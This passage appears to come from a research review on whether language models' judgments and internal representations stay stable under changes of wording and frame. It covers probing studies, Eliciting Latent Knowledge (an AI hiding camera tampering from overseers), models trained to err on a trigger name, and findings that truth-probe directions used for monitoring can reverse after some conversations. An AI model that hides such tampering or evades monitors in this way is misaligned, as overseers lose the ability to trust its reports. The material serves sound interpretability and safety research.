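As in the small-edit study, a model's agreement with people on a fixed set of dilemmas reveals little about whether it will react as they do when the dilemmas change. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes-2.5, a small open model, agreed on only 35%. But OpenHermes-2.5 was better at matching which dilemmas produced large shifts in people's judgments when the consequences or emotions changed.

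Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't include morally irrelevant changes as a control. Chance alone would be unlikely to push nearly every model in the same direction, but some of the shift could come from adding text to one side of the dilemma. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as a sentence about the gang leader's car, would help separate the effect of extra text from the effect of the moral change. The researchers could also increase or reduce the shifts in one model by changing its activations.

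### Can models pick out the facts that matter?

A model can overlook an important fact and still give the same verdict, so another approach is to ask it which facts are relevant. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models to list the morally relevant features of a case. People then compared pairs of answers without having to agree on a verdict. On 12 cases from earlier research, no model did significantly worse than members of the public. But on 12 new cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse at identifying the relevant features.

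The differences were modest. According to the researchers' statistical model, assessors would prefer the human answer to Claude's about 59% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 53%. The researchers also chose the best human answer to each case but used each model's first answer, which favoured the humans. This can't easily explain why the models did worse on the new cases, because the researchers did the same in both experiments.

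More recently, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They gave 1,000 cases to eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all set to reason at length. They then added irrelevant material: a short emotional or neutral story before the case, extra details within it, or an unrelated conversation with a chatbot.

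To compare a model's lists of features, the researchers used another model to represent each feature's meaning as numbers. They matched each feature with the most similar one in the other list and averaged the similarity scores, which had a maximum of 1. Lists made with and without the added material had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The added material often changed how many features a model listed, but the content appeared to stay much the same.

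These two studies are consistent with each other. The 2025 study compared models with people, whereas the 2026 study compared each model with itself, so a model that missed the same crucial fact every time would have scored well. The newer models may also be better at the task.

The 2026 study also tests only for stability. As Kilov and colleagues point out, a model that produced the same generic list for every case would appear perfectly stable. The low similarity between lists for unrelated cases rules this out, but it doesn't show that a model would notice a single changed fact in an otherwise identical case, such as whether a patient had consented. A study could test for this by changing one relevant fact at a time and checking whether the matching item on the list changed.

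### How much of an answer comes from the facts?

Kunievsky and Evans measured how much models' answers change with the situation and with the wording, using the same scale for both. They wrote estimation questions about everyday matters such as travel, health and personal finance. They gave each question 12 versions with different purposes, usually by changing a number such as the user's income. They also produced 10 phrasings by translating the question through other languages and back into English, and collected 25 answers to each prompt.

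They then divided the variation in a model's answers into three shares. Suppose a model has to estimate how many trucks someone needs to move some boxes, and its average answers are as follows.

| | Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 boxes | 1 truck | 3 trucks | 2 trucks |
| 1,000 boxes | 5 trucks | 7 trucks | 6 trucks |

The overall average is 4. The average for each of the two numbers of boxes is 2 away from it, so the variance due to purpose is 2² = 4. Each phrasing is 1 away from its row's average, so the variance due to phrasing is 1² = 1. If repeated answers to the same prompt have a variance of 3, the total variance is 8. Purpose then accounts for 50% of the variance, phrasing for 12.5% and randomness for 37.5%.

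In the experiment, purpose accounted for about 20% of the variation in two small Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and about 50% in three larger models (12 to 70 billion). The larger models did better on the test in this respect, but they also reacted more to phrasing, which counted against them.

The truck question comes from *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025), an earlier version of the study. Rewording the question barely changed the 8-billion-parameter model's average answer and accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation. But the model also gave similar answers for 150, 500 and 1,000 boxes. The 70-billion-parameter model's estimate rose clearly with the number of boxes, though it also varied more with the phrasing. A test that only reworded the question would have ranked the smaller model higher.

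Even a ratio of the two shares can be misleading. If purpose accounts for 20% of a model's variation and phrasing for 2%, then purpose makes up 91% of the variation that the prompt explains. For a model with shares of 50% and 10%, the figure is only 83%, even though its answers depend much more on purpose than the first model's do. Kunievsky and Evans therefore use the harmonic mean of this ratio and the purpose share. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. The first model scores 0.33 and the second 0.63.

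These measures don't test whether an answer is correct, so a model that recommended fewer trucks for more boxes could still have a high purpose share. The share also depends on how large a change the researcher makes, since going from 150 boxes to 1,000 should alter the estimate much more than going from 150 to 160. The figures are therefore better for comparing models on the same questions than for judging how well any one model follows the facts. All five are conversational models from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning models can respond more to the facts without responding more to the phrasing.

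## Do models keep a record of the situation that does not depend on the wording?

A model that recommends the gamble after reading about 400 deaths may have failed to work out that the other 200 people would live, or it may have worked this out and responded to the word "die" anyway. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they have to examine the model's activations.

### Training on one wording and testing on another

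A strong test of whether a model represents an outcome separately from its wording is to train a linear probe on one wording and test it on another. Suppose a researcher writes several hundred versions of the disease problem, in which the sure program saves between 50 and 550 of the 600 people. Each version has a gain wording, such as "450 people will be saved", and a loss wording, such as "150 people will die". The researcher trains a probe on gain prompts to detect whether the sure program saves a majority, then tests it on new prompts without further training. The accuracies below are invented, and guessing would give 50%.

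| | New gain prompts | Loss prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 93% | The activations represent the outcome in much the same way under both wordings |
| Model B | 96% | 51% | The probe relies on something specific to the gain wording |
| Model C | 96% | 5% | The probe detects whether the stated number is large |

Model A's result is good evidence of a shared representation, while Model B's shows no transfer. Model C's result is worse than chance because a large number means many survivors under the gain wording and many deaths under the loss wording. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a probe that had learned only which of two slots was larger. When the researchers reversed the rule, the probe's score at two layers fell to 0, where chance is 0.5.

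Chance-level transfer doesn't prove that a model lacks a shared representation. If every training prompt uses the gain wording, a probe can succeed by relying on the stated number and miss a shared direction that also exists. Training on several wordings and testing on another makes this less likely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* used this method to test a signal about the prompt's instruction, leaving out each of five wordings in turn. The signal transferred to the left-out wording in the deeper layers but not reliably in the shallow ones, where one wording scored as low as 0.40.

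### What can a probe learn by itself?

A probe may also learn the task from its own training examples, using little information from the model. Control tasks help detect this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on an early language model, ELMo, to identify parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of 45 labels, so a probe could learn the task only by memorising each word's label.

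A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its high score on the control task showed that it could memorise nearly all the answers, so its success on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the accuracy gap between the real and control tasks was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

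In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) designed a control for probes that look for situations instead of words. They studied a small model trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text included the starting grid, the commands and the final grid, but not the grids in between, which the probe had to recover. They then relabeled the same programs as if the commands had different meanings and trained a second probe on those labels. If the second probe does worse, even though the altered rules are no harder to learn, the model must have contributed some knowledge of the real rules. They found evidence that it had.

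Neither control shows that a model uses the information a probe reads, because a probe doesn't change the model's computation. Probes can also respond to things that should be irrelevant. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* with probes for whether a statement is true.

### Beakers and rooms

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, made an early attempt to read whole situations from activations. They tested two language models, BART and T5, on two collections of texts. Texts in the first described beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Texts in the second came from an adventure game in which a player explores rooms, opens chests and picks up keys. They trained linear probes to recover the state of everything after the last step.

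The text often leaves these facts unstated. If a chest contains only a key and the player picks up the key, the chest is empty, even if no sentence mentions this. The table compares the probe on T5 with simpler methods.

| | Single beakers right | All beakers right | Single game items right | Whole game state right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
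| Guessing that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guessing the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

T5's activations clearly contained information about the situation. The probe was right about single beakers 75.5% of the time, but guessing that nothing had changed was right 62.7% of the time. The probe got every beaker right in only about one text in seven.

Li and colleagues showed that the models used some of this information by swapping activations between two texts. Both texts started with the same beakers, but one ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They ran the model on the first text but replaced its activations for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. If the activations represented the beakers' contents, the model should have behaved as though both beakers were empty, a situation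 that neither text described. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% in the original runs.

The study didn't train probes on one wording and test them on another, and it did not establish whether the models' mistakes came from errors in the stored state. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) found that tests based on models' predictions gave different results from the early probing work, and suggested that the models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it.

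### Which person is the nurse?

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did change the wording in a later study, *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Each of their texts gave the country, job and favourite food of two people. They trained probes on simple template sentences such as "Carol lives in Italy", then tested the probes on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations.

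Finding the right words in the activations isn't enough. For "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist," a probe might detect both names and both jobs without showing who does which. The solution relies on an earlier finding that the activation at each of these words is roughly a sum of two parts:

activation = content + binding.

The content part identifies the word, such as "Greg" or "nurse". The binding part works like a coloured tag. Greg and his job share one colour, and Laura and her job share another. A *propositional probe* finds the names, then the countries, jobs and foods, and attaches each of these to the name with the best-matching tag.

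To locate the tags, Feng and colleagues removed the difference between two people's tags, so that the model could do no better than chance at saying who lived where. They then looked for changes to a name and a country that would together restore the correct answer. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the tags. When the researchers swapped those dimensions between two people, the model answered as if the two had exchanged countries, so the model uses the tags.

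The next table gives the results for Tulu-2-13B. Overlap is the number of facts in both the recovered list and the true list, divided by the number in either. A probe that gets five of six facts right and one wrong has an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71. Guessing would score close to zero.

| | Templates | Stories | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: all six facts right | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| Probe: overlap | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
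| Asking the model: all six facts right | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| Asking the model: overlap | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

Although it was trained only on English texts, the probe recovered most of the facts from Spanish ones. This is evidence that different wordings share a representation. But the people's names stayed the same, and the English stories often kept words such as "Italy". Moving from gain to loss wording is harder in one respect, because "400 people will die" doesn't contain the number 200. The model would have to subtract before it could represent the survivors in the same way.

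Feng and colleagues also tried to mislead the model by putting "Always answer the opposite" before the template texts. The model's answers were then completely right for only 7% of texts, while the probe was completely right for 98%. This is only weak evidence that the record stays accurate when the model is misled, because a model usually has to represent the right answer to give its opposite.

In a more demanding test, the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. Its answers then had no overlap with the facts, but the overlap between the probe's output and the facts fell only from 0.78 to 0.68. The share of texts for which the probe got all six facts right fell from 26% to 9%, so this training may have damaged the record or made it harder for the probe to read.

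The last test used texts that stated the genders of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the model's answers and its tags were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, although the tags were much less biased than the answers. Feng and colleagues infer that stereotypes affect both the record and the answers that the model bases on it. Similarly, a model might misrepresent a situation because of how it is framed, then respond to the framing again when making a choice.

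### Answering without a running inventory

The texts about Greg and Laura describe a fixed situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on situations that change. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes and then gives instructions to put in, remove or move objects. It ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model must complete.

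If a model kept an updated inventory as it read, a probe on the last word should find every object. In CodeLlama-13B, such a probe located fewer than 30% of the objects mentioned in the text (chance was about 12%). A different probe, which only classified whether an object was in the box named in the question, was right nearly 90% of the time (chance was about 50%). The activations therefore contained the answer to the question but no consistent record of all seven boxes. The researchers also couldn't read updated box contents from the activations at the instructions themselves.

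The model can answer correctly because it gathers the relevant facts once it reaches the question. For an object placed in a box, this works roughly as follows:

1. Attention links the object to the box number in the same phrase.
2. When the question names a box, attention finds earlier mentions of that number and retrieves the positions of the linked objects in the text.
3. Attention carries these positions to the last word, where later layers use them to look up the objects and make their names more likely.

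The model handles the removal of an object differently, by marking the object with a kind of "removed" tag that makes the model less likely to name it in any box. This shortcut didn't cause errors in the original test texts because each object appeared in only one box.

The tag also shows that probes can read information the model doesn't use. Probes could tell from the activation at the box number that an object had left that box. Erasing this information did not bring the object back into the model's answer, while erasing the tag at the object's own name did.

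Tang and colleagues predicted that the shortcut would fail in texts where it matters which box an object left. They tested this on CodeLlama-13B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
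| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat example is odd because Box 0 never contained the hat, so a reader might suspect a typo. The pill example is clear. Erasing the tag in that case corrected about 73% of the errors, which strongly suggests that the tag was causing them.

These findings are compatible with the beaker study. The parts of BART and T5 that Li and colleagues probed process a text in both directions, so the activations at a beaker's first description can reflect what happens to it later. Llama models process text from left to right, so a later instruction can't change the activations at earlier words. Even in BART and T5, probes rarely recovered a complete state. Feng and colleagues also collected their facts from different positions in the text and didn't show that the model combines them in one place.

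In the disease problem, then, a model might not work out the number of survivors until a question requires it. A researcher who probed the activations before the question could wrongly conclude that the model never represents gains and losses in the same way. The box experiments also required immediate answers, whereas a reasoning model could write out the contents of every box after each instruction.

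### Paraphrases in activation space

The studies so far looked for particular facts. Another approach is to test whether paraphrases produce similar activations in general. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, tested nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters on 1,400 groups of sentences. One group starts with "What is the official language of France?" and adds a paraphrase about which language has official status there, a related question about the national currency, and an unrelated question about the longest river in South America.

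They looked for directions along which activations change a lot when the meaning changes but little under paraphrase. For a direction v, they calculated the ratio

(average squared change along v when the meaning changes) / (average squared change along v under paraphrase).

A direction with averages of 9 and 1 has a ratio of 9 and mostly reflects meaning, while one with averages of 2 and 4 has a ratio of 0.5 and mostly reflects wording. The directions with the highest ratios were clearest in the middle and later layers.

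To test whether these directions affect the output, the researchers replaced the part of an activation that lies along them with the matching part from another sentence. They used KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes, to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed.

| Source of the replacement | Change in output across the nine models |
|---|---|
| A paraphrase | 0.03 to 0.05 |
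| A sentence with a different meaning from the same group | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| A sentence from another group | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The large changes in the lower rows show that the directions influence what the model does next. The small change in the first row is less informative because the researchers chose directions along which paraphrases differ little, so swapping those parts between paraphrases should have little effect. However, they tested the directions on different sentences from the ones used to choose them, so the small change does show that the pattern extends to new paraphrases.

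The method doesn't separate meaning from wording completely. When Dasgupta and colleagues swapped everything outside the chosen directions, the output changed about as much for paraphrases as for sentences with different meanings, which suggests that some of the meaning lies outside those directions. They also calculated the directions separately for each group, so they haven't found one part of activation space that represents meaning for all sentences. And two questions about France can differ in meaning without describing different situations.

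Similar results exist for instructions. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) measured how asking "What emotion does this text express?" changes the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct as it processes a story. The change was largely the same for three rewordings of the question. In a model that also handles images, the change depended less on the exact wording in later layers than in earlier ones. The instruction probes described earlier showed the same pattern across layers.

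### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

A useful record of a story should also help a model notice when a new event conflicts with what came before. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 pairs of stories. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories. She has never worried about her diet in the coherent story, but she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in the incoherent one.

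The sentence about the order is identical in both versions of the story, so a probe can't distinguish the versions from that sentence's words alone. Probes on the sentence's last token still identified the incoherent stories about 80% of the time, so its activations must have reflected the earlier text. By the end of the story, accuracy had dropped, and for the smaller models it was only about 50% to 60% (chance is 50%). The models may have lost the information, or it may have stayed in the activations at the earlier sentence, where attention could still retrieve it if a question required it. The box experiments make the second explanation plausible.

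When the researchers asked for ratings, however, most models barely distinguished the two versions. On a scale where 7 means fully coherent, Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B did much better, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61, and Qwen3 8B gave 6.17 and 5.00 with reasoning switched on. A model's activations can therefore contain information about a conflict that the model barely uses when asked to rate the story.

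The probes may partly have detected surprise, since they were much less accurate at separating incoherent events from merely unexpected ones. The models were also more sensitive to events that clash with a setting, such as rain in the desert, than to behaviour that clashes with a character's traits, while human readers showed no such difference. General knowledge is enough to make desert rain surprising, but a model has to keep track of the story to represent Mary as a vegetarian. The exact accuracies are also uncertain because there were only 25 pairs of stories.

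In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made seven kinds of small change to conversations and asked models yes-or-no questions about them. In one example, someone who is asked whether they left oranges in the garage replies "I left the watermelons there", implying that they left no oranges there. Changing "watermelons" to "oranges" reverses the answer. Other changes should leave the answer the same, so the study tests for both over-invariance (keeping an answer that should change) and sensitivity to wording.

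The researchers altered conversations by hand, and none of the ten models answered both the original and all its altered versions correctly more than 49% of the time. This standard is strict because a single mistake counts as failure. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the two best models, was right on about 79% of the originals and 74% of the altered conversations. It did equally well whether the change reversed the answer or preserved it.

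Many of the errors may have little to do with how models represent the conversation. GPT-3.5 was right 94% of the time when the correct answer was "no" but only 53% when it was "yes", which suggests a preference for saying "no". The researchers also found that the model became more accurate when they switched off part of certain layers. This shows that some of the model's computations interfere with its answers, but not whether the model keeps a record of the conversation. The models were mostly small and are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

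### From paraphrases to frames

The best evidence that models keep a record that doesn't depend on wording comes from simple facts about named people and which person each fact belongs to. Feng and colleagues could read these across templates, stories and, less reliably, two languages, though only in one model. In many models, short questions with the same broad meaning also seem to produce similar activations when they are worded differently. No one has shown such a record for a whole situation that changes over time, and the box experiments suggest that some models answer questions without building one.

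None of these experiments varies a morally or practically loaded frame, such as whether an outcome is described as a gain or a loss, or who tells the story of a quarrel. Few researchers have trained a probe on the facts of a decision in one frame and tested it in another, although there is more work on probes for truth and ethics. The disease problem would be a good place to start because its numbers are easy to vary. The probe should read the activations after the question, because the model may not compute the outcomes before then. If the probe transfers between the wordings, swapping activations between them could show whether the model's choice depends on the shared record.

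## Do representations of truth and ethics survive a change of frame?

Probes can read some simple facts from a model's activations, such as which of two people is the nurse. Alignment researchers want a more general internal signal of whether a statement is true, which they could check against what the model says. The signal would have to keep its meaning when the wording, instructions or conversation changed.

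### What happened and what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem behind this wish in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). Suppose a company trains an AI system to predict what its security cameras will show, then uses it to search for actions after which the footage is predicted to look good. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looked fine whatever happened. The system may contain information about the tampering, because this helps it predict the footage, but the people watching would never find out. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such information.

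One approach is to train a second system, a *reporter*, to answer questions using the first system's activations. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* states what is happening according to the first system. A *human simulator* states what a person watching the footage would believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with a diamond on a pedestal.

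| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond still there? | Human simulator: is the diamond still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The human simulator is over-invariant, because the theft changes the situation but not its answer.

The Center received 197 proposals for training a direct translator. One was to penalize reporters whose answers change a lot when the first system's activations change only a little. The Center's counterexample was a system that stores its information as sentences, because adding "not" hardly changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning.

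A linear probe for truth is a very simple reporter, and one early experiment with such probes was encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes usually still recovered the right answer, especially from the middle layers. But a single trigger word is a much narrower change than a new wording or a long conversation.

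### Truth and the word "not"

"The patient survived" and "the patient did not die" state the same fact, so a truth probe should classify them the same way. Early probes often failed this kind of test. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on statements without "not" did not work on statements with it, as reported in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026).

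An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations at one layer contain two numbers about a sentence. The *truth* number is positive if the sentence is true and negative if it is false. The *match* number is positive if the sentence names a city and its own country, even if the sentence contains "not". The match number is twice as large as the truth number.

| Sentence | Truth | Match | Probe score: truth + 2 × match |
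|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +2 | +5 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | +2 | +3 |

In the first two sentences, the two numbers have the same sign. Training a probe only on sentences like these doesn't separate the two numbers, so the probe uses both and gives more weight to the larger one. It then gets both negated sentences wrong. If the truth number were larger, the same training would produce a probe that got all four sentences right.

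Researchers can separate the truth axis from the match axis by including both plain and negated sentences. In the calculation given in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), they first subtract the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones, separately for plain and negated sentences. In the example, this gives (2, 4) for plain sentences and (2, −4) for negated ones. Adding the two results gives (4, 0), which points along the truth axis alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 8), which points along the match axis alone.

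Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler used two directions of this kind in 2024 to explain why the earlier probes had failed. A general direction separated true from false statements with or without "not", while a second direction reversed when "not" appeared. Poulis and colleagues later found that their relative strength changes from layer to layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger's team had analysed, each explained about 33%. The general direction dominated in the middle layers.

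The probes behaved as the example predicts. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain statements sorted new plain statements almost perfectly but ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards. In the middle layers, it worked well on both. A probe that fails on negated statements may therefore be reading from too early a layer, before the model has combined "not" with the rest of the sentence.

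The truth direction also changed when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements. In many layers, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the original. Different wordings of the instruction produced similar directions, so asking for a judgment mattered more than the exact words.

Probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to statements that required counting how many of five listed cities are in a given country. This matters for framing experiments because the loss version of the disease problem also requires arithmetic. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model.

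A model can also contain a truth signal that doesn't shape its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probe results with the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. Probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly from every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect it. Post-training corrected those answers.

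Laubrock found the opposite when models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often ranked them in the wrong order, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Simple classifiers based on short word sequences also separated the texts, so the probes may have detected word patterns rather than a representation of who wrote each text.

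### Fitting a truth direction and testing it on "opposite day"

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a truth direction keeps its meaning as a conversation develops, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

They started with yes-or-no questions that have clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its reply and once with "No", and recorded the activation at that word. This shows how the model represents both replies, including one it would never give. They then fitted a linear probe to separate factual replies from non-factual ones on 90% of the questions and kept the other 10% for testing.

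To summarize the results, they calculated a margin. If φ is the probe's score for a reply, then

margin = sum over questions of [φ(factual reply) − φ(non-factual reply)].

If the probe gives the factual reply a score of 3 and the other reply −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores the other replies higher than the factual ones.

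The first test was a short conversation in which the user announces "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. After this announcement and two example questions, the margin was negative. The announcement changed the reply that the user wanted but not the facts about sound. The probe may therefore have tracked the reply that the prompt called for, which is usually also the true one.

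Lampinen and colleagues dealt with this by adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training examples, still labelled according to the facts. The new probe's direction had to separate true from false replies whether or not the user had asked for opposites. They used this stricter probe in their later experiments.

### Two conversations that reversed the direction

The researchers next replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After each conversation, they tested general questions and questions about its topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

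The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, but in both conversations it became negative for questions about the topic, even with the stricter probe. The model's own answers changed similarly. The table shows the percentage of these answers that were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
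| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | | 0% |

The researchers found a similar reversal when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of using someone else's script. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The researchers also extended the chakras conversation with a request to review the earlier replies for problems, followed by a self-critical answer. This moved the margin partway back, but not above zero.

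Explicit fiction had much less effect. The margin hardly changed after the model had supplied a story about a civilization inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious, but far less than after the conversations.

The reversal also varied with model size. It was similar but somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The smallest model may be worse at following a long conversation, so size itself may not be the cause. Qwen3 14B, from a different model family, showed the reversal on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't use it for the longer conversations, because it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right even without a conversation beforehand.

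They also fitted an ethics direction, using yes-or-no questions about ethics. Its only test was opposite day, where it reversed in both Gemma and Qwen. They fitted it on ordinary prompts, without the opposite-day examples they later added for facts, so it may have tracked the requested reply instead of right and wrong. The experiment doesn't show what happens to an ethics direction when someone retells a dilemma from another point of view or describes the same harm in milder words.

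### Role-play or a change of belief?

Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing and that its underlying knowledge or beliefs need not have changed. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) similarly treats personas as contexts that reorganize a model's other representations.

Some of the evidence fits both role-play and a change in the model's beliefs. Someone who was persuaded that chakras exist would still know that sound can't travel through a vacuum, so the stability of general facts doesn't favour role-play. The weak effect of stories doesn't favour it either, since people don't usually believe fiction. The argument between two copies of the model is better evidence for role-play, because if the margin measured belief, the model's beliefs would have to change every time the other copy replied.

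Easy reversal doesn't settle whether a model believes the new claims, because a belief acquired during a conversation might well be easy to reverse. It is also unclear what more belief would require. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) draws on work by the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguishes playing a role from realizing it. To apply this distinction, researchers would need to know whether the model relies on the new claims outside the role, for example when planning a task that depends on them.

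A third possibility is that the direction never represented truth. The opposite-day examples ruled out that it only follows a request for opposite answers, but it might still track which reply fits what the model has already said. A probe using this direction would then reflect what the conversation treats as true, which would make it closer to the human simulator than to the direct translator.

An earlier result makes this more plausible. Feng and colleagues found that a probe still recovered facts about people even when the model was instructed to give the opposite answer. Their probe read the words that stated the facts, whereas Lampinen's team read the model's reply. A model could represent the facts accurately at one position while its representation of the reply changed at another. The two studies used different models and kinds of fact, so a direct test would need to probe both positions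 in the same conversation.

On any of these interpretations, a monitor that relied on this direction could classify the model's false answers as factual in the conversations where people most needed the monitor.

The study covers only a few conversations, and these add claims and arguments, so more than the frame changes. The researchers counted denials of consciousness as factual, which some philosophers would dispute, although the chakras conversation avoids this problem. They also read the activations after supplying a reply, so the main results can't show whether the direction influences what the model says.

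A separate steering experiment changed the model's activations before it answered, along a different direction that normally made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same change made "no" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely. An intervention that works in a short prompt may therefore have the opposite effect after some conversations.

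### Is the program correct?

Computer code allows a cleaner test, because running a program can show whether it works, however the prompt is worded. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for a correctness direction in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used a neutral prompt, which contained only the task and the program, and a "concept" prompt, which also told the model to consider how correct the code was.

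The method that worked best subtracted the average activation for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones. It then used the resulting direction to choose the correct program from four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

On the BigCodeBench benchmark, directions fitted with the concept prompt were 63% to 69% accurate when tested with the same prompt, but only 37% to 55% accurate with the neutral prompt. These figures come from activations at the last token. On HumanEval, another benchmark, a direction fitted to Mistral with the neutral prompt was 65% accurate with that prompt and 34% accurate with the concept prompt. For Qwen, accuracy fell only from 75% to 68%.

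Accuracy for Mistral was still only 39% when Ribeiro and colleagues used the concept prompt for both fitting and testing, so failure to transfer doesn't explain the whole drop. The concept prompt seems to have made correctness harder to read at that position, whichever prompt they used to find the direction.

They also tried to remove irrelevant differences by pairing each correct program with a copy that contained one inserted bug. Averaged across models and prompts, directions fitted to these BigCodeBench pairs were right on 83% of new pairs of the same kind. But when used to choose among four independently written programs, they were right only 20% of the time, compared with 57% for directions fitted to ordinary failed attempts. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 48% and 53%. Recognizing a damaged copy of a program evidently differs from recognizing a working program, even though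 both tasks appear to test correctness.

### A soothing description of a useless tool

Researchers could ask a model about its own state instead of fitting a probe, but those reports also change with the wording. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the models had to rate their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats the ratings only as outputs and makes no assumption about whether the models feel anything.

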